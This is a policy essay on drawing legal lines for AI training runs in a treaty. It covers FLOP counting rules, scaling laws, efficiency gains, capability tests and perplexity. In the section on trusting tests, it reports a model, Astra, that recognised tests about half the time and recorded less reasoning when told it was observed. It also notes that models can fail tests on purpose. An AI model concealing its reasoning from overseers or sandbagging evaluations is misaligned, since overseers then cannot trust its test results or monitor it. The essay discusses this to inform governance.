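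Pistillo and Villalobos propose 15 per cent instead, in a recommendation for American law. They start from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.15. They think the smallest improvement that can be told apart from noise is about 2 per cent. To cut the error by 2 per cent, the developer has to multiply the computing by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, which is an increase of 14.4 per cent. They round this up to 15. The 2 × 10^24 FLOP in the example is an increase of 22 per cent, so they would count it.

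But this law only describes the effect of more pre-training of the same kind. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the computing used in pre-training. A percentage rule would therefore be a poor way to decide which modifications are safe, though it may be tolerable for sparing small companies from paperwork.

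**Number formats.** Chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so at the same utilisation the run in the example would take 13 days instead of 26. The European Commission counts every operation equally, so the total would still be 9 × 10^24. If a treaty instead counted two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, the total would fall to 4.5 × 10^24, and a developer could fit twice as many operations under the same limit by switching to 8-bit numbers. An inspector using the hardware formula would also need to know which format the chips had used, because a wrong guess would put the result off by a factor of two.

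**Runs split in time or between firms.** If a treaty counted each run separately, a developer could stop at the limit and then start a new run from the same weights. Adding up the computing across runs prevents this. The European Commission also counts the training behind any existing weights that a developer merges or uses as a starting point. Casper and colleagues would treat firms in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they couldn't avoid the limit by dividing the training between them. That rule doesn't cover a company that publishes a partly trained model for an unrelated developer to finish.

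Under an international agreement, a company in one country could start training a model and a company in another could finish it. The second country's regulator would need a record of the computing already used to produce the weights. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that explains the purpose of each activity and shows how the developer calculated the computing used for each, including any estimates and exemptions. If such a report had to accompany the weights, computing done in the first country would be much less likely to be left out of the total.

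One proposal would add a separate threshold for cost, since a developer can use less computing by paying people to write its training data. A cost threshold is sensible within one country but would be awkward in an international agreement, because wages, electricity prices and subsidies differ so much that the same project could be above the threshold in California and below it in China.

### How existing laws count

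Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before they begin the main pre-training run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that they will exceed the threshold. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it carries the burden of proof, and the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

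The guidelines are not legally binding. They do show how the European Commission intends to enforce the law, and it has had the power to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The AI Act regulates products, which limits its use as a template for a treaty on training runs. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release, so a law written this way might not have covered it, however much computing it had used. A treaty could borrow the EU's counting rules, but it would have to apply them to unreleased models too.

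California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), applies to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. They must publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The FLOP total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to a reader's comment on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds. The hypothetical project in the table would fall below California's threshold even on the broadest count. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from developing or storing a model, as well as from using it, according to a California Assembly committee. But the law requires disclosure rather than limiting what companies may build, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

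Casper and colleagues list the bill that became New York's RAISE Act among the measures in which duties depend on how much development costs or how much computing it uses.

The 10^26 threshold appeared earlier in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about models above that threshold, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. It counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not have avoided it by switching to integer arithmetic, a loophole the AI Act's wording leaves open. Pistillo and Villalobos observe that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. It has since been rescinded, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes.

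Crossing any of these thresholds triggers legal requirements but does not forbid the training run, so legislators could leave the counting rules fairly loose. A treaty that forbids runs above its threshold would need tighter rules than any of these laws contain.

### The definitions in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft agreement, on the If Anyone Builds It website, forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, so at least some abandoned experiments would count as runs.

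Pre-training is the run that first optimises a model's parameters on large datasets, before anyone adapts the model to a particular task. Post-training is any run after that. It also includes all further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect, even if the developer is continuing the original pre-training. Many of these models are already above 10^24 FLOP, so under a purely cumulative count even a small correction to one of them would be illegal. Classing all new work on them as post-training avoids this problem because the drafters can set a separate limit for it.

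The boundary between pre-training and post-training could still cause disputes. Reinforcement learning counts as pre-training if it comes before the model is adapted to particular tasks and as post-training if it comes afterwards, although the chips may be doing the same work. If the treaty sets different limits for the two stages, a developer has a reason to describe its work as whichever stage has more computing left under its limit.

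If Anyone Builds It has a stricter rule on number formats than the EU. Inspectors would count both the actual operations and their equivalent in 16-bit operations and use the higher figure, so a developer couldn't bring its total below the actual number of operations by changing format. The 8-bit version of the example run would still count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A 32-bit version would count as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the treaty converts operations by their number of bits, as it does when measuring chip speed.

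Article II is less clear about work that happens outside the training run. The attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning are probably part of the run, because the process can't optimise the parameters without them. Practice text that another model wrote months earlier probably isn't, since writing it changed no parameters. In the example, that would leave out 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's ceiling. The article also doesn't specify whether to add up the computing from several post-training runs on the same weights. Treaty drafters could fix both problems by following the EU in counting the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including data that developers discard, and keeping a running total for each model.

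## How well does the amount of computing predict danger?

Even a perfect count of FLOP would measure the computation used to train a model, not the harm it could do. Larger runs have usually produced more capable models, and more capable models can usually do more damage. Both relationships are imprecise, and the first has weakened since 2024 because developers have found ways to get more capability from smaller runs.

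### The case for computing

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the amount of computing was the best available measure for identifying models that might be dangerous, although it tracks capability only roughly. One advantage is that the developer knows the figure early, because a large run can use tens of thousands of chips and the company has to estimate the total before it can plan and pay for the work. A cloud provider can then check the estimate against the chips' activity without seeing the model's design or training data, which would matter a great deal between rival countries.

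Cost also rises with computing. Heim and Koessler estimated that the chip time for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, using a rental price they called optimistic. A threshold in that range spares most universities and small firms. It is also fairly hard to cheat, because a developer that uses less computing with the same methods and data gets a worse model. A limit on test scores is easier to get around, since a developer may be able to make its model fail the test while keeping the ability it measures.

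The record seemed to support this view when GPT-4 was still a leading model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued at the time that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most computing. If that pattern held, new dangers would probably appear first in the largest runs, which are the easiest to find by counting FLOP.

### What scaling laws predict

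The link between computing and capability rests on scaling laws, which Kaplan and colleagues documented in 2020. These laws relate the computing used in pre-training to the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a single token, −ln p is 2.3 if the model gave it a one-in-ten chance and 0.69 if the chance was one in two.

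A model's loss, a measure of its error, falls along a smooth curve as the computing used to train it grows. With the exponent of −0.15 that Pistillo and Villalobos use, ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, a fall of 29 per cent. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 29 per cent.

But the risk a treaty addresses depends on what a model can do, and a 29 per cent fall in prediction error doesn't correspond to any known ability to break into a bank or design a pathogen. The amount of computing correlates with prediction error, prediction error with abilities, and abilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call computing a very crude proxy for risk.

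Smooth progress in prediction can also produce sudden changes in what a model can do. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the attack about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it will succeed about 12 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 82 per cent. Someone who tracked only completed attacks would see almost none at first, then a serious threat one or two models later.

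Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, headed an AI company's research lab, Cohere For AI, when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The paper argues that scaling laws have been shown to hold only for loss. Some abilities do follow a regular curve: performance at writing code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of computing. Others improve erratically, and many published laws rest on fewer than 100 models. Companies mostly use the curves to plan their next run, but a treaty would need precise forecasts several years ahead, where Hooker thinks the laws are weakest.

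MIRI, which wants a ceiling on computing, largely agrees with her about this. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous model. It adds that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both are improving quickly.

### More capability from less training

The clearest recent example is GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less computing than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of training runs. Each earlier generation of GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that continuing the pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Instead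 OpenAI released a smaller model that was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason step by step let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and get similar results.

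These estimates are based on limited data and cover only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more computing on GPT-5 once its experiments are included. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the old pattern has returned.

GPT-5 was not the only exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of those larger runs produced models that were no better than competitors trained with less compute. A FLOP threshold would have identified the largest runs in that period, but not reliably the most capable models.

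Hooker offers earlier examples. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because the computing used in training depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much computing as training one with 176 billion if the smaller model is trained on 22 times as much text. The comparisons therefore show that models with few parameters can perform well, but not necessarily that they can be trained with little computing.

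Distillation is better evidence that small runs can be enough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the larger model it was trained to imitate and took about 3 per cent of the computing. But the larger model had to be trained first. Distillation lets developers copy an existing capability with little computing, which is worrying if the capability is dangerous, but it is less useful for creating a capability that no model has yet.

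### Gains after training and differences between models

A user can also improve a model without training it further, by letting it reason for longer, having it try many answers and keep the best, or giving it search and other tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, including some further training as well as better prompting and tools, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computing during use could make a model trained below a compute threshold as capable as models above it. The gain has limits, because a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But on at least one test, performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

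Adding the computing a model uses to reason to its training total would not work well. A model that is legal when it thinks for a minute would become illegal if it thought for a day, so the rule would have to govern how people use a model as well as how developers train it. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists longer reasoning among the changes in risk that current thresholds don't capture.

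The danger at a given number of FLOP also depends on the kind of model. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, specialised biological tools take about a hundred times less computing than general-purpose models and depend more on data quality. President Biden's executive order therefore set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six without being clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to just under half of the training data. A single FLOP threshold would be too high for some biological models and too low for harmless systems that need a lot of computing, such as models that serve many languages.

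The total FLOP used in training does not reflect some factors that affect how dangerous a model is. If two developers build otherwise identical models but only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, that model is much safer to release, even though the FLOP totals may be nearly equal.

### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing produces. If it grows by a factor of g each year, after t years a training run of 10^24 FLOP can produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 10^24 × g^t FLOP at the start. Estimates of g differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

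The usual estimate is that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that range from just under 3 to 4, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But a figure based on pre-training leaves out the reinforcement learning that made GPT-5 possible.

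*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post that also appears on MIRI's website, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks has fallen. It includes post-training and covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores, the author fitted a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach it. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave 57-fold, which the author rounds to 60.

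Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that a reliable method would not give yearly rates ranging from about twofold to 30,000-fold for different scores. He first blamed two unusually inefficient models, but withdrew that objection when the author removed them and still got rates of 16-fold and 44-fold. Shah's other objections are stronger. Newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks than for real work, and they often reason for longer, which moves some of the computing from training to use. He still agreed that threefold a year is too low for this kind of progress. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance of a rate between twofold and 200-fold.

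Epoch AI's review found published estimates and error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess, including post-training, is 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The table adds a middle rate of 6, which is well inside that range.

| Yearly gain | What the figure describes | What a 10^24 run is worth after two years, in first-year FLOP | Years until a 10^24 run matches a first-year 10^26 run |
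| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Illustrative middle value | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 1 × 10^26 | 2.0 |
| 16 | Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 |
| 60 | Catch-up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 |

At the slowest of these rates, treaty members would have several years to notice the problem and respond. At 16-fold a year, a run one hundredth the size of a frontier run at the treaty's start would match that frontier run's capabilities within 20 months. The faster figures are probably more relevant to a treaty, because they measure how soon a developer below the threshold can do what once took a run above it. But they include gains that depend on copying a stronger model, so they may overstate how fast progress would be if nobody could train stronger models.

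Meanwhile, cheaper chips and larger budgets put more runs above any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold would therefore catch a growing number of harmless models and miss a growing number of capable ones.

### Effective compute

One proposed correction is to count "effective compute", which is the actual computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A run of 10^24 FLOP that uses methods nine times as efficient would count as 9 × 10^24. In principle, a limit in these units would not weaken as methods improved.

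In practice there may be no single multiplier. Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000, although the experiments stopped at 10^18 and nobody knows whether the curves continue that far. The multiplier also depends on how performance is measured. Using loss gives effective compute the same weakness as scaling laws, and using a benchmark lets a developer make its model underperform.

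Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use the measure for now. Developers can't reliably forecast it before a run, and outsiders may need to see a company's methods to check it. That would be a lot to ask of an American company with a Chinese inspector, or a Chinese company with an American one. They think the measure is more useful inside companies, which can use it to compare their own models and decide when to retest them.

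### Trigger or ceiling?

Koessler and colleagues would use the amount of computing only to select training runs for scrutiny, a role that Heim and Koessler call an "initial filter". They argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that having to register places little burden on a harmless developer, but that restrictions on what people may do with a model require careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks.

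This is also Heim and Koessler's reply to Hooker. They accept that the amount of computing is a poor guide to risk but say that she overlooks how existing laws use it. A company can escape most of the duties by showing that its large model is harmless.

I think that reply works for false alarms but not for missed dangers. If a company trains a dangerous model below the threshold, nobody assesses it, so a filter fails as a ceiling would. Heim and Koessler expected the link between computing and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. That is plausible at a yearly gain of 3 but much less plausible at 16. Hooker would replace the fixed number with an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric itself. Either change could improve a filter, but Hooker's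 ranking would make a strange ceiling, because some models are always in the top tenth, even if none is dangerous.

MIRI's draft agreement sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ceiling. MIRI wants the ceiling because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

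The argument shows why waiting for test results is dangerous, but it doesn't make FLOP any better at predicting them. The support for MIRI's number comes from experience. Companies have already trained models with well above 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI believes that these don't yet pose the danger it cares about most, superintelligence. A ceiling below the compute used for existing models can be set without a scaling law that forecasts what larger models would do. But it would also forbid a lot of work that is probably harmless, since a run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars.

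That experience is reassuring only while training methods stay roughly the same, so MIRI would also restrict research. Inspectors of monitored runs would allow algorithms that existed before the agreement and flag newer ones. If such controls cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 16-fold to twofold, a 10^24 run two years later would match a 4 × 10^24 run at the start, instead of a 2.6 × 10^26 run. The ceiling on run size might also reduce the gain, since the transformer experiment suggests that many improvements help only in large runs.

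Progress could still continue in several ways. Epoch AI thinks that better data accounts for most of the recent gains, and an inspector may find it harder to recognise an improved dataset than a new algorithm. MIRI claims only that its agreement would limit improvements in data "to some extent". Distillation is an old method, so a list of permitted algorithms would presumably include it. The draft also lets people keep using models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, so developers could use those models to train smaller ones. This would probably bring small models closer to the old frontier without taking them far beyond it. MIRI might accept that, but a government worried about terrorists might not.

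Research controls also can't slow progress until they are in force, and MIRI imagines a gap of one to two years before its agreement takes effect. If training efficiency improves 3-fold each year, a 10^24 FLOP run at the end of that gap would be equivalent to a run 3 to 9 times as large at the start. If it improves 16-fold each year, the equivalent run would be 16 to 256 times as large. MIRI acknowledges the problem and would let the parties change the limit, but it describes even the initial limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence.

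## Could the line be drawn at what a model can do?

A limit on what a model can do would apply to a dangerous model however little compute its developer had used, so better training methods would not weaken it as they weaken a limit in FLOP. Most leading AI companies already set such limits for themselves, but they mostly apply them to finished or nearly finished models. A ban on training runs has to work before the dangerous model exists.

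### How company policies use capability thresholds

A company normally begins with a threat model, a plausible account of how its AI could lead to severe harm. It sets a capability threshold at the ability the AI would need for this to happen, and staff then test new models for that ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. The most common threat models concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

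These thresholds mostly trigger safeguards, and a company that crosses one can add them and continue. Eight of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting development. Meta's comes closest to a ban, because Meta will stop developing a model that reaches the critical level if nothing can reduce the risk. Anthropic relaxed its condition in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

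Companies word their thresholds loosely ("meaningful" assistance, "significant" help) and grade the same danger differently. OpenAI would rate a model High if it helps someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. Microsoft would rate the same model High if it regarded that person as medium-skilled and Critical if low-skilled. A committee can settle the matter inside one company, but two rival governments would each prefer the lenient reading for their own models.

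The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a model reaches the top tier, its developer therefore has to add a higher one. This approach is useful for planning safeguards, but a ceiling that worked the same way would rise whenever a model reached it.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

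OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. No company can test for the Critical level directly, since that would mean attacking real critical systems, so assessors have to infer from simulations whether a model reaches it.

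On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused some training before announcing in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model at that level. The framework allows models at the Critical level if they have safeguards, so OpenAI then released Astra but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

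The two announcements were 25 days apart, almost long enough for 100,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If a ban took effect only after a finding was confirmed, a less cautious developer would have time for another very large run, and the dangerous model would already exist.

A treaty could instead adopt the August standard and forbid further training once the developer can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. This rule would take effect earlier. It would also encourage developers to test thoroughly, because they would have to rule the ability out to keep training, whereas a ban that requires a confirmed finding rewards them for not looking too hard. But poor tests can rule out very little, so the rule might stop many harmless runs. OpenAI also made both judgements about its own model, and a rival state would be unlikely to accept such a self-assessment.

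### Judging a model before it exists

To stop a run like Astra's in time, somebody would have to forecast what the model will be able to do, test unfinished versions of it, or draw conclusions from its predecessor.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on the results of 38 existing models, then used one of them to predict how AI agents would perform on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. That method uses a model's release date to estimate its Elo rating, a score based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and converts the rating into a test score. For the start of 2026, it predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, of 54 per cent for agents with simple supporting software and 87 per cent for the best agents.

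Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for its Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the upper forecast was reasonably close. But the 33-point gap between the two forecasts depends largely on how much work people put into prompts and tools after training, which a regulator can't know when it approves the run. The method also leaves out recent gains from letting models reason for longer. Above all, it predicts what the industry will achieve by a given date, while regulators applying a treaty need to know what one planned run will produce.

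To forecast the result of a single run, the developer could train several smaller models in the same way and extend the trend. Scaling laws make such forecasts fairly reliable for prediction error, but much less so for particular abilities. A treaty could allow for forecasting errors with a safety margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line is a 50 per cent success rate on a hacking test, and that forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A run with a forecast of 40 per cent would have a 16 per cent chance of crossing the line. To cut that chance to 1 per cent, the regulator would have to refuse every run with a forecast above about 27 per cent. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest acceptable forecast would be between 3 and 4 per cent, and the regulator would have to refuse almost every run.

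Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which assessors can test. This lets assessors observe what a model can do instead of predicting it, but an early checkpoint may be much weaker than the final model. The blogger thezvi reports in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that Britain's AISI found a substantial gap between the version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview it first reviewed and the final one. The problem is worse during pre-training, when the model can do little except continue a text. Assessors would have to post-train each checkpoint to find out what it could become. Testing would also take time, and the model would keep changing in the meantime unless the treaty required the developer to pause for each test.

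A treaty could forbid a larger training run if the developer's previous model was already close to the line. Assessors can study that model for months, with its post-training and tools, but the regulator would have to allow for progress since its release. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) says that AI capabilities double about every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At the cybersecurity rate, a model released ten months after its predecessor would be four times as capable, by whatever measure is doubling.

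An average rate does not predict sudden change. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when one upgrade began to produce groundbreaking results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Tests of the previous model would probably have underestimated the upgrade. If hacking ability jumped in the same way, a regulator that relied on tests of the previous model would approve the training run.

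### How far anyone can trust the tests

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In March 2026 it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a treaty had drawn its line at 20 hours, the United States could have argued in good faith that the model was legal, and China that it was not.

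The horizon also depends on how often the model has to succeed. A commentator quoted by thezvi put the same model's horizon at under 4 hours for 80 per cent success and under 5 minutes for 99 per cent. A bank that wants an AI to handle payments may care most about the 99 per cent figure. A hacker who can try again after each failure can manage with a much lower success rate, because ten independent attempts with a 50 per cent chance each will succeed at least once 99.9 per cent of the time. A treaty concerned with attacks should therefore probably use a low success rate, although that is where METR's measurements reach their limit first.

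A test can also go from too hard to too easy before diplomats agree on a threshold score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard supporting software. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the task. An inspector who used only the standard software would have underestimated the model's best score by about 37 percentage points, so a treaty would have to specify the software as carefully as the questions.

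Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra did so about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. This problem most affects tests of how a model chooses to behave. Tests of ability can only understate what a model can do, because it can fail a hacking task on purpose but can't complete one that is beyond it. A score above the line is therefore strong evidence of danger, but permission to train would have to rest on a score below it, which is weak evidence of safety.

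### Automated research and general ability

Since tests of particular dangers stop being useful so quickly, some recent proposals use broader measures. Fist and colleagues, whose proposals mostly come from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, so they favour preparations that would have few drawbacks if the danger never came. OpenAI has similarly asked governments for common ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently build ever more capable successors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy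 window is open. We need to act*, adds that such self-improvement is not happening today.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives an example of what such a threshold could be. One version of its Critical level for self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. An observer who waited three months to confirm that pace would see about three new generations of models. The threshold also measures the pace of a company's research, which no single run determines, and outsiders would need the company's internal records to check it. Fist and colleagues want governments to develop ways for states that distrust one another to verify agreements. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain leverage in negotiations, but a longer lead is unlikely to make China more willing to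 open its records.

Another possible trigger is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, and the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a trigger set at 175 (an invented figure) would be reached about seven months after Astra. Using many tests makes the index less sensitive to the quirks of any one of them, but a score of 175 doesn't mark any particular change in what a model can do. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ because the size of a point depends on the statistical assumptions behind it, so ten points near the top may not be the same improvement as ten points lower down.

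Epoch AI also revises its scores. It gave OpenAI's o1 model 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one. The difference is trivial for researchers, but treaty members would have to decide whether a recalculation could make a legal model illegal. Like the separate tests behind it, the index can only rate models that are already trained.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that is available during training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by their perplexity on data held back from training. Its logarithm is the loss, the measure of prediction error used in scaling laws, so:

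perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table uses OpenAI's scores as The Free Press Journal reports them. The perplexities and probabilities are calculated from those scores, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The probabilities are geometric averages.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Abilities that appeared |
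| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Level not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The earlier ones weren't obvious in advance either. A treaty's members might therefore be able to tell from perplexity that another jump is near, but not whether it will come in medicine or in hacking.

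Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Eight days after his post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposed successive capability thresholds. It included perplexity alongside other evaluations and made the ability to monitor a model the first criterion. Pachocki had not named a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

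Perplexity suits a ban on training runs better than most capability tests do. Software can calculate it repeatedly during pre-training, so a developer could stop a run when it reached the limit. Perplexity also reflects improvements in the model's predictions that come from better algorithms, which a FLOP count doesn't. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone for this reason.

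However, it barely reflects gains from post-training. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted most of that progress. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The AI researcher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount of data.

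Companies' scores aren't directly comparable either, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, with a total loss of 200. One company divides the text into 250 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80 per token. The other uses 300 tokens and reports 0.67, which makes its model look much more advanced. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they had made no specific proposal and could easily adjust for this. The usual adjustment is to report bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by ln 2 and by the number of bytes. Both models in the example then score 0.29.

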